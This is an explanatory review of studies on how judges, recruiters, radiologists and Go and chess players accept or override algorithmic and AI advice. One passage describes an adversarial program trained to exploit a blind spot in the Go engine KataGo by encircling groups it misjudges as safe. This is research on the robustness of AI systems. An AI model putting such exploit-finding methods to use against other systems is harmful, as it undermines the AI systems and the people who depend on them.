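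Knowing the source of advice can help a doctor judge more than its accuracy. A colleague with the same training may overlook the same things as the doctor, so their agreement adds less than it seems to, and an equally accurate AI that makes different mistakes deserves more weight. The doctor can also infer from the source what information the adviser lacked. CheXpert, the AI in the experiment with 227 radiologists, was given only the X-ray, so a radiologist could sensibly discount its predictions for patients whose history changed the likely diagnosis and accept them for others. That would be a selective use of the label because it combines knowledge of the source with the details of the case.

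Discounting AI advice is prejudice when the discount is larger than the source's quality justifies. *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* separated the label from the true author by having students rate exam questions written by ChatGPT or by a medical educator, under either label. Students rated questions as less relevant when they were labelled as ChatGPT's, but rated the questions ChatGPT had actually written as more relevant than the educator's. The differences were small, with average relevance scores all between 5.64 and 6.00 out of 7, but the label shifted ratings in the wrong direction.

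"AI" is also a broad label. It covers both a classifier from 2019 and a language model from 2026, and a doctor who has learned to distrust one has learned little about the other. Discounting a particular system's advice because of its errors on similar patients can be good judgement. Applying the same discount to all AI advice will be too harsh on some systems and too lenient on others.

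## Judges and hiring managers who override algorithm scores

Some bail judges have used the same risk score for years, so they know its advice far better than a doctor in an hour-long trial knows a new AI's. Researchers can also look up whether a released defendant returned to court, and employers' records show how long a new employee stayed. But these records lack about half of the information needed to judge an override.

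### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing a defendant until trial, and the judge orders detention instead. A detained defendant can't miss a court date or commit a burglary, so nobody learns whether the override prevented anything. If the judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained, the outcome is visible. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. Hiring managers face it too, since they never see how a rejected applicant would have worked out.

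Researchers can't safely assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same score if judges detain people for good reasons that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. Overrides would be most valuable in those cases. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, a study of sentencing in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac relied on a similar assumption.

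A better solution is to use the chance assignment of defendants to judges. In many courts, the judge who hears a case depends on when the police made the arrest, so over many cases each judge gets a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, and their records show roughly how the whole mix behaves when released, including the people a stricter judge would have detained.

### Sixty-two bail judges

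*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system that rated defendants' risks of missing a court date and of being arrested again, mostly from age, criminal record and current charges. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. The judges released 54% of those defendants and detained 12% of the ones it recommended releasing, so they overrode it in 18% of all cases.

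A judge can override an algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or because they are stricter or more lenient than its designers. To isolate the first reason, which corresponds to discrimination rather than response bias, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared the resulting misconduct with an estimate of what would have followed from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. To make this estimate, they took only defendants below a given score, plotted each judge's release rate against misconduct among those released, and extended the fitted line to a release rate of 100%.

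| Who goes free | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| The defendants the judges chose | 15.9% |
| Defendants drawn by lottery | 14.7% |
| The algorithm's choices, overridden at random as often as the judges overrode them | about 14.4% |
| Defendants with the lowest scores, at the judges' release rates | about 13.5% |

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery.

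The 14.4% is a rough calculation from the published estimates and the natural benchmark for indiscriminate resistance. The judges' actual figure is higher, which suggests that on average they overrode the algorithm slightly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. That conclusion is uncertain, because the estimates for the lottery and for random overrides could each be off by about two points. The 2.4-point gap between the judges and the algorithm is much more certain, with a standard error of 0.5.

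The judges recorded no decision before seeing the recommendation, so adoption rates can't be calculated. But the recommendation clearly had some influence, because release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it switched from release to detention.

### What set the better judges apart

Ten per cent of the 62 judges is about six, and the margin of error runs from none to about a fifth of the 62. Only about 5% of the judges did better than a machine-learning model that used the same information as the points system. It is more certain that the judges differed in performance. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise.

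Angelova and colleagues separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest. Those judges had 3.5 points more misconduct than the algorithm would have had, and the rest had 1.5 points less. Both figures are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers used the same records to sort the judges and to compare them.

The two groups overrode the algorithm equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked alike on the factors it used. Years of experience, gender, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor did not predict who was in the stronger group. Former police officers were less likely to be in it, but this could easily be chance, given how many traits were tested.

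The weaker and stronger judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted much. They were also more likely to release people whose files noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which did predict misconduct. And they overreacted to dramatic events. After they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

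The stronger judges' advantage may have come partly from the conditions they set for release. They were 13 points more likely to require supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, judges who order them will seem better at choosing whom to release than they are.

Even so, the results suggest that some experts resist AI advice selectively and keep doing so over time, but that experts in general do not. Longer-serving judges were not more selective, and in the chest X-ray experiment, experience did not predict which radiologists gained from the AI. Experience may not help judges because they rarely find out when they have detained someone unnecessarily, though they may hear about it when they release the wrong person.

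A court that wanted to let only the successful judges override the algorithm would struggle to identify them. Even with about 600 cases per judge, estimates of individual performance are generally too imprecise to be reliable.

### A county where the score did worse

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, had better reason to resist the algorithm's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomised whether judges saw a risk score in 1,891 cases. The judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature.

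Randomisation partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. It made the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same share of each would have offended if released on a signature. If a smaller share of one group was released this way and then offended, the judges must have imposed bail on correspondingly more of that group's would-be offenders, even though nobody can identify them.

Seeing the algorithm's score did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Judges who had not seen it disagreed with its recommendation in 30% of cases, compared with just under 25% for those who had, so seeing the score reduced disagreement by less than a fifth. The judges' resistance seems justified, because the score on its own made more mistakes than they did in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

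However, the score may have been too strict rather than bad at ranking defendants. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges who had not seen it imposed bail in 25%. Most defendants would not have offended, so a stricter rule makes more mistakes even if it ranks people equally well. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in strictness by matching release rates, but this comparison does not, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

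### Managers who overruled a job test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The data from after the test was introduced cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

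The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed. The median stay was only 99 days, and the firms spent the first weeks of each job on paid training. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter, so it contained useful information.

The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one went unhired. They divided each manager's total by the maximum possible with the same applicants and vacancies. This exception rate averaged 22%.

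Managers who overruled the test more often made worse hires, the opposite of what we would expect if they overruled it only when they knew something useful about an applicant. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) was associated with hires staying 6 to 7% less time, or about six days less for the median worker. The test also helped less at locations where managers overruled it more. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation above average.

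Indiscriminate exceptions would also have shortened stays, because they replace greens with yellows and reds. Greens stayed 11% longer than yellows, and yellows 20% longer than reds. By a rough calculation, a manager who ignored the colours would have an exception rate of about 32% and average stays about 8% shorter, so each ten-point rise in the exception rate should shorten stays by about 2.5%. The observed drop was more than twice that. The managers who overruled the test most may have chosen worse than at random, or they may have been weaker recruiters in other ways. The gaps between colours may also be wider among all applicants than among those hired, which would bring the predicted and observed figures closer together.

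Firms later hired some of the applicants they had first passed over, so Hoffman and colleagues could observe some of the outcomes that are usually missing. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed in the job about 4% longer than that yellow, a difference that could be due to chance. Yellows and greens passed over for a red stayed 12% and 14% longer than that red. Applicants who are still available and interested a month later may be unusually keen on the job, so they don't perfectly represent everyone the managers rejected. But the comparison provides no evidence that managers had good private knowledge when they made exceptions.

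The data also don't record job offers. If every green applicant turned down an offer, a manager who then hired a yellow applicant would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held in applicant groups with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened.

Hoffman and colleagues studied recruiters who usually did not supervise the people they hired, and so had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Managers who work closely with their staff may know more. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested this at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where chance determined whether a manager or an algorithm chose an analyst's cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose. The experiment did not involve overrides, but it shows that managers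 can have useful knowledge.

### Overrides that change the outcome

Parole officers' overrides are harder to evaluate than hiring decisions, because an officer who rates someone as riskier usually supervises that person more closely. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 parole cases in Georgia near the cut-offs between levels of supervision. Officers raised the recommended level in 1,254 cases and lowered it in 941. Within three years, police had rearrested 55% of the people whose level an officer had raised, 63% of those whose level an officer had lowered, and 62% of the rest.

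Parolees were assigned to officers by chance, and the researchers used this to estimate the effect of the overrides. Raising a parolee's supervision level reduced reoffending, while lowering it had no significant effect. The overrides that raised supervision therefore seem to have worked, but this doesn't show that the officers chose the right people. Closer supervision of randomly chosen parolees might have reduced reoffending just as much.

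The same difficulty affects a larger body of research, on offender risk assessment, in which professionals' overrides look worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies in which assessors could change an offender's risk level. Among offenders whose level was changed, the original level ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender about 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the new level. In Ontario, *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* found that 94% of overrides raised the risk level, and that predictions generally became less accurate. If a higher level brings supervision that prevents an offender from reoffending, a sound override will count as a mistake. This could explain some of the decline in accuracy, but nobody has measured how much.

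For a time, a software fault caused a child-protection tool to show some hotline workers the wrong risk score. The workers used the tool to help decide which reports of maltreatment to follow up. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova knew what score the tool should have displayed, so they could identify the errors without relying on later outcomes for the children, which could be missing or affected by the workers' decisions. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong. This is good field evidence of selective resistance, but the errors came from a malfunction, and workers may have been less able to spot those the tool made when it was working as designed.

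Child-protection workers also seem to be selective about which scores they consider. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. This is sensible if middling scores carry little information, and the same habit would have helped the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment.

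Two randomised trials suggest that workers can benefit from a score even when they are free to refuse it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills) found that giving child-protection workers an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo) found that a score led supervisors to direct more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and that later maltreatment referrals fell. Neither result shows whether the workers refused the right recommendations.

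### Goals the score leaves out

Professionals who override a score may be pursuing a goal the score doesn't measure. *Man and machine* calls this the omitted payoff problem. It is most serious in sentencing, where judges may consider what punishment a crime deserves. In Virginia, strictly following the risk algorithm would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other defendants', according to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). Youth predicts reoffending, but a judge may think it makes a defendant less blameworthy. Judging that leniency only by reoffending would treat a moral judgement as a bad prediction. Other overrides are harder to defend, because the Virginia judges' overrides were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

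The objection is weaker against the bail study, because the law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also tested several other goals judges might have had. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they divided defendants by race, age, education or severity of charge, at least 74% did worse in every group. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. These tests can't detect every motive, so a judge who releases the sole carer of a small child despite a high risk will still look like a poor forecaster.

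Judges also have their own careers to consider. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and that their behaviour returned to normal soon after. Misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases, and suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can presumably defend the decision more easily if things go wrong. In both studies, how often judges followed the advice seems to have depended partly on who would be blamed, a factor unrelated to whether the advice was right.

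Pressure from other people affects retail managers too. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* found that managers at a large retailer improved on a model's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made the forecasts worse when they gave in to pressure. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who overrode a model's stocking recommendations. Only 7% of their overrides for company-owned shops were downward, compared with 37% for independent shops, whose owners preferred to stock less. Many of the products the managers left out would probably have sold.

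## Go and chess players learning from superhuman engines

Go and chess players have widely adopted machine advice, and they usually find out within hours whether ignoring it was a mistake. Bail judges and hiring managers seldom get such feedback when they override a score. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Until 2016, professionals had good reason to ignore Go programs, which played no better than amateurs. That year, Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, expected to win all five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, but lost four.

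AlphaGo was never sold. Players could first study with a superhuman program in February 2017, when a free program called Leela adopted similar methods. Stronger free programs soon followed. Professionals may not consult any program during official games, so any change in their moves after 2017 must have come from what they had learned beforehand, not from a machine's advice during the game.

### How professional play changed

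Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, scored the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played from 2015 to 2019. For each move, a program called Leela Zero estimated the player's chance of winning after the move actually played and after the best alternative it could find. The researchers averaged the difference over each player's 15 moves:

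move quality = average of (winning chance after the player's move − winning chance after the program's best move)

A score of 0 means that every move the player made was as good as the program's choice. Before February 2017, professionals lost an average of 2.47 percentage points per move. Afterwards, the average loss fell by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Serious errors, defined as drops of at least ten points, became a third less common, and the worst mistake in a game became about a fifth smaller.

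Nobody recorded which players studied with a program, so the evidence for the link to AI is circumstantial, though there is a good deal of it. Move quality had been nearly flat before 2017. Players' moves also began to match the program's first choice more often. Professionals in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. An expert the researchers interviewed said that people in Japan regard Go as an art form.

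Other researchers scored 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in much the same way and also found that play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. To measure novelty, they found the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game on record. After AlphaGo, professionals played these new moves more often, and the moves became associated with better decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones, which may have improved their play.

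*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) concludes that professional Go players seem to learn from observing an AI's reasoning process, so watching a superhuman program win may not have been enough to teach them. AlphaGo's games in 2016 showed them only its moves, whereas the programs they could run from 2017 also showed alternative moves, the winning chance for each and the likely continuation.

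Players became more alike as they left the old strategies. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional matches from 2003 to 2021 and found that knowledge advanced while diversity fell. Both can happen if professionals replace the same traditional openings with the same new ones. In a survey of chess players reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of respondents agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style.

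Professionals seem to have learned more than openings, however. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly the different parts of a position depend on one another, using games from 1980 to 2026. Modern professionals maintain more of this interdependence than their predecessors did, and superhuman programs playing each other maintain only slightly more, if any. Memorising openings wouldn't obviously produce this result.

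### Who gained most

Choi and colleagues found that players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. They expected this, partly because earlier studies had found older professionals more distrustful of algorithms. The result is also consistent with the slider experiment, in which dermatologists with more years of practice used the advice less. But older professionals may have improved less because they spent less time studying with the programs, or were slower to change habits they had held for decades, rather than because they distrusted the programs.

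The extra improvement among young players was concentrated in the opening, at 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180. If these figures are simple averages, the later 150 moves contributed about 0.02 points each, a tenth of the opening figure. Choi and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty early in the game, when there are few stones on the board and nobody can calculate what will follow, so players used to depend on convention. It should also be easier to learn from a program about positions that recur often, and positions late in a game rarely do.

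Players at every skill level improved, the weakest slightly more than the strongest. Move quality rose by up to 49% in the bottom two deciles and up to 45% in the top decile. By contrast, Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program far weaker than the best humans. Professionals either ignored it or studied with it and gained nothing, and a sensible player would have expected little from it. The difference is a kind of selectivity between advisers, but it doesn't show whether the same players can tell an adviser's good suggestions from its bad ones.

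### Training against chess computers

Chess players began training with machines much earlier, when the machines were still beatable. Chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained practically unavailable in the Soviet Union until 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses this difference to compare players in the two regions, with a database of over 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games.

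Access to chess computers raised players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, by about 11 points. This modest gain would raise a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50% to just under 52%. Western players had the advantage only until Soviet players got the machines too. Since the researchers knew where players lived but not whether they owned a chess computer, the effect on those who trained with one was probably larger.

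Only players weaker than the best chess computer available at the time benefited. Early models played like amateurs and later ones like grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess), so the benefit gradually reached stronger players. Players with fewer tournaments nearby also gained more, which suggests that the computer mainly replaced scarce human opponents. The Go programs, by contrast, were better than every human player, and they showed players what to do rather than only playing against them.

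But Gaessler and Piezunka also found that players with access to chess computers were less successful at turning an opponent's blunder into a win. They attribute this to computers not losing concentration as people do, so players who practise against them see fewer careless mistakes and get less practice at punishing them. If studying with an engine that almost never errs has the same effect, experts may become worse at noticing errors as they come to rely on the engine. It is plausible that they would also become worse at noticing the engine's own errors, but nobody has shown this.

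### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach chess ideas that existed in a machine but not in human play. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. The researchers looked for its ideas in four steps:

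- They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves.
- They compared the activity inside its neural network along the line of play it preferred with the activity along inferior lines. A "concept" was the simplest pattern that was consistently stronger in the preferred line.
- They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if that version then did better on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
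- They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's own games described the concept better than patterns from human games did, and dropped another 27% of what was left.

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, 12 to 16 in total. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The puzzles were randomly assigned to the first or final round.

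| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop from two squares further on, provoking a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the black king just enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. The sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster called another move from the same concept useful, but described part of the plan behind it as "not natural".

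The scores are evidence that grandmasters can learn from such examples, but weaker evidence than the paper implies. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and that much variation implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would still be unlikely to arise by chance, but no comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson. The researchers acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general.

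*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. In those cases they misjudged a move they had already thought of, perhaps because it broke a principle that works in most positions. Doctors who consider the right diagnosis and dismiss it may make the same kind of mistake, but a grandmaster can play through the next ten moves and see why the rejected move works.

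### What the games offer that a clinic lacks

One advantage of studying Go is that hardly anyone disputes the machine's superiority. The best human players have Elo ratings of around 3,800, while the programs' ratings far exceed 4,000, and a professional who doubts a program can test it by playing against it. In the chest X-ray experiment, by contrast, whether the AI beat the typical radiologist depended on whose diagnosis counted as correct.

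Engines also give players quick and complete feedback. Shin Jin-seo, then the world's top-ranked Go player, told an interviewer that programs had made the old custom of discussing mistakes with other players after a game "almost meaningless", because the programs show how much each move changed the chance of winning.

Players can also test the advice. A Go program typically suggests three to five moves, with a winning chance for each and the next five to ten moves it expects. Someone who doubts a suggestion can enter the reply that seems to refute it and see how the program responds. This works only for people who can follow the program's response. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the sequences chess engines recommend are often beyond what most players can manage, especially non-experts. Expertise makes this kind of advice easier to accept because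 an expert can understand the reasons for it, whereas a classifier that gives a dermatologist only the word "malignant" provides no reasons.

The players also study away from the games in which they have to make decisions, with no patient waiting and no colleague watching. A player who later adopts an engine's opening doesn't have to retract an answer given a minute earlier, unlike the dermatologists with sliders. Players also have a strong incentive to learn, because a professional who refuses to study with the programs will soon lose to people who do.

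The Go results show that experts can accept a lot from a machine. But these results measure learning over months or years, not responses to individual pieces of advice, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts adopt AI advice.

### When accepting everything looks like good judgement

The scoring makes it harder still to tell whether players were selective. Choi and colleagues judged moves with Leela Zero, one of the programs that professionals were studying. If Leela Zero picks a bad move, a professional who copies it gets a perfect score for that move, and one who plays a better move loses points. Schut and colleagues likewise counted a puzzle as solved only if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

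Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluation of the moves. Younger professionals won 53.1% of their games against older ones before 2017 and 58.5% afterwards. Choi and colleagues put the gain at 2.4 percentage points after adjustment, with better opening moves accounting for about a fifth of it. This suggests that what the players learned was useful, but one would expect that even if they had accepted all the engines' advice.

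When an engine is nearly always right, being selective about its advice has almost no benefit on average. Suppose a player disagrees with an engine about 1,000 positions and the engine is right in 990. A player who always defers to the engine will be right in 990. Another player accepts 95% of the engine's right moves and only 10% of its wrong ones. That is a d′ of about 2.9, better than any group of doctors in the studies of image reading, but this player is right in only about 950 positions. Selectivity helps only if the player can accept nearly all the good advice and still reject some of the ten errors.

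Contests in which players may consult engines offer some indirect evidence. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, found that performance in these contests was unrelated, or even negatively related, to players' original chess ability. If strong players were valuable because they caught the engine's mistakes, the relation should have been positive. Skill at working with the engine did matter, but it was separate from chess ability. Strong players overruling the engine too often could explain a negative relation, but the strongest players may also have had less practice with engines than the enthusiasts who specialised in this form of chess.

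#### Fortresses and encircled groups

Testing whether experts can tell when an engine is wrong requires positions where it is wrong and a person can know it. Chess fortresses are the classic example. In a fortress, one side has lost so much material that it would normally lose the game, but its remaining pieces and pawns form a barrier that the other side can never get through, so the game is a draw. An engine may still show a large advantage for the stronger side, because the extra material counts heavily in its evaluation and it can move pieces back and forth for dozens of moves without reaching the point where the lack of progress becomes obvious.

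A strong player can see that a fortress holds without calculating every move, by checking that every route in for the attacking king is closed. The engine's evaluation gives a further clue, because its advantage usually grows with deeper search in a winning position but tends to stay the same in a fortress. Players who know this have a reason to reject a particular evaluation without distrusting the engine in general, which is what selective resistance requires. Modern engines recognise many simple fortresses, so the remaining errors are rarer and probably harder for people to spot.

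The best-known errors by Go engines involve groups of stones that form a ring. A group survives if the opponent can't fill all the empty points next to it. In 2022, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go engines. The program could get KataGo to build a ring around a small group, then slowly surround the ring from outside. KataGo kept evaluating the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, though it otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

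Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the project, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based opponent without computer help during play. A competent human player would normally notice the danger to an encircled ring several moves before KataGo reacted. This is clear evidence that experts can recognise some of a superhuman engine's errors.

It is much weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. Professionals had been studying with programs of this kind for about five years before a computer search exposed the weakness. They may never have encountered it, because such rings seldom arise between good players, and an error that never affects a real game is not worth looking for. Pelrine also knew what to look for, whereas a professional reviewing an ordinary game has no warning that an evaluation is one of the rare wrong ones.

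Lee Sedol's single win against AlphaGo came closer to spontaneous detection of an engine's error. In the fourth game, Lee found a move that AlphaGo had rated very improbable, and the program's estimate of its chances stayed high for several moves after its position had begun to collapse. But Lee was trying to beat the program, not deciding whether to take its advice, and a player looking for an opponent's weakness is likely to be more suspicious than a student looking for the best move.

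None of these cases shows how often players accept an engine's advice when it is right and how often they accept it when it is wrong. An experiment could measure both rates by asking strong players to judge positions before and after seeing an engine's evaluation. Some positions would be fortresses, which the engine wrongly evaluates as winning, and others would look similar but actually be winning. Players who had merely learned to distrust engines in blocked positions would reject the engine's evaluation of both kinds. For endings with seven pieces or fewer, the experiment could check answers against complete databases, which give the correct result of every position, instead of relying on an engine's opinion.

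Chess is well suited to such work. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, lists reliance on advice among the things researchers can measure in human players, along with confidence and thinking time. Researchers have already tested how players respond when a chess adviser's quality suddenly falls. The survey also points out that an engine that makes strong recommendations without indicating when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. In a fortress, a well-calibrated engine would show that the large advantage it reports is doubtful, so the player would not have to detect the error unaided.

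## How experts move from discounting AI to accepting it uncritically

Go professionals went from ignoring programs to studying with them within about a year, and rightly, because the programs had become better than any human. Experts in other fields can make the same shift when the AI still makes mistakes they should catch. The danger is greatest when these experts are poor at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

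In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, giving a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63. Suppose these people become as inclined to accept advice as they were to reject it, so that c is −0.63, but get no better at judging it. They would then adopt 80% of correct advice and 66% of wrong advice. In the earlier example, where a person is right on 70% of 1,000 cases and the AI on 85%, assisted accuracy would rise from 77% to about 84%. But in the 105 cases where only the person is right, they would keep their correct answer 36 times instead of 84. A hospital that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement, even though it had lost most of its protection against the AI's errors.

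A similar shift appears within a single experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, then saw a language model's answer with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each citation supported the model's answer and could then revise their own.

| | Adopted the AI's right answer when first wrong | Gave up their right answer when the AI was wrong | d′ | c |
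|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| No citation seemed supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published counts. Physicians accepted far more of the AI's advice, both right and wrong, when a citation seemed to support it. Their d′ was also lower, but that could be chance because there were so few wrong answers. Relying on the citations was reasonable, since the model was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw a supporting citation and on 66% of the others. But the experiment can't show that the citations caused the higher acceptance, because the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the answers, and those already persuaded by an answer may have been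 more likely to see support for it.

### Blood clots in the lungs

Radiologists who use an AI in their daily work have become much less likely to reject its findings. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis examined 117,063 scans from a large academic hospital system that doctors had ordered because they suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs). Eight sites introduced the AI between August 2019 and July 2022. When it detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert with a heat map over the suspicious spot. Other scans keep their place and get a grey mark.

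In the first year, radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the scans the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. They agreed with 97% of the AI's negative reads, but that is weak evidence that they trusted it. Radiologists found a clot in only about one scan in ten before the AI was introduced, so a radiologist who ignored it completely would still agree with at least nine in ten of its negatives.

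Rejection rates varied widely between radiologists. The median radiologist's rate fell from around 20% to zero. The 95th percentile, which reflects the most sceptical radiologists, fell from about 65% to 30% by the second year, then rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists may have deferred too much at first and then gone back to relying more on their own judgment. Some of that movement is probably noise, because many radiologists read few of these scans. A radiologist who rejects one of two flags in a year has a rejection rate of 50%.

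Radiologists who rarely looked at the AI's evidence rejected its flags about as often as those who looked most. The software recorded how often they moved the cursor over the image that had triggered an alert. Those who did so for 8% of alerts and those who did so for 45% both rejected about 19% of flags, while a group in between, at 26%, rejected only 9%. The researchers think the group that looked least bypassed the AI and the group that looked most vetted it. If so, the rejection rate alone cannot distinguish radiologists who barely look at the advice from those who examine it closely.

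### Learning or deference

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall in rejections. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI's flags were usually right, or they may have gradually stopped evaluating the flags for themselves. Either would lower the rejection rate, so the rate alone can't show which happened. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are real clots and 12 are false alarms.

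- If radiologists first reject all 12 false alarms and 18 real clots, and later only the 12 false alarms, their rejection rate falls from 30% to 12% and they miss nothing.
- If they first reject 30% of both kinds and later 12% of both, the rate falls by the same amount, but they end up accepting ten or eleven of the 12 false alarms.

Researchers would need an independent verdict on the flagged scans to tell which happened, such as one from a panel of specialists who reread a random sample without seeing the AI's answer. They could then calculate, for each year, how often radiologists accepted the AI's flag when the clot was real and how often they accepted it when it was a false alarm.

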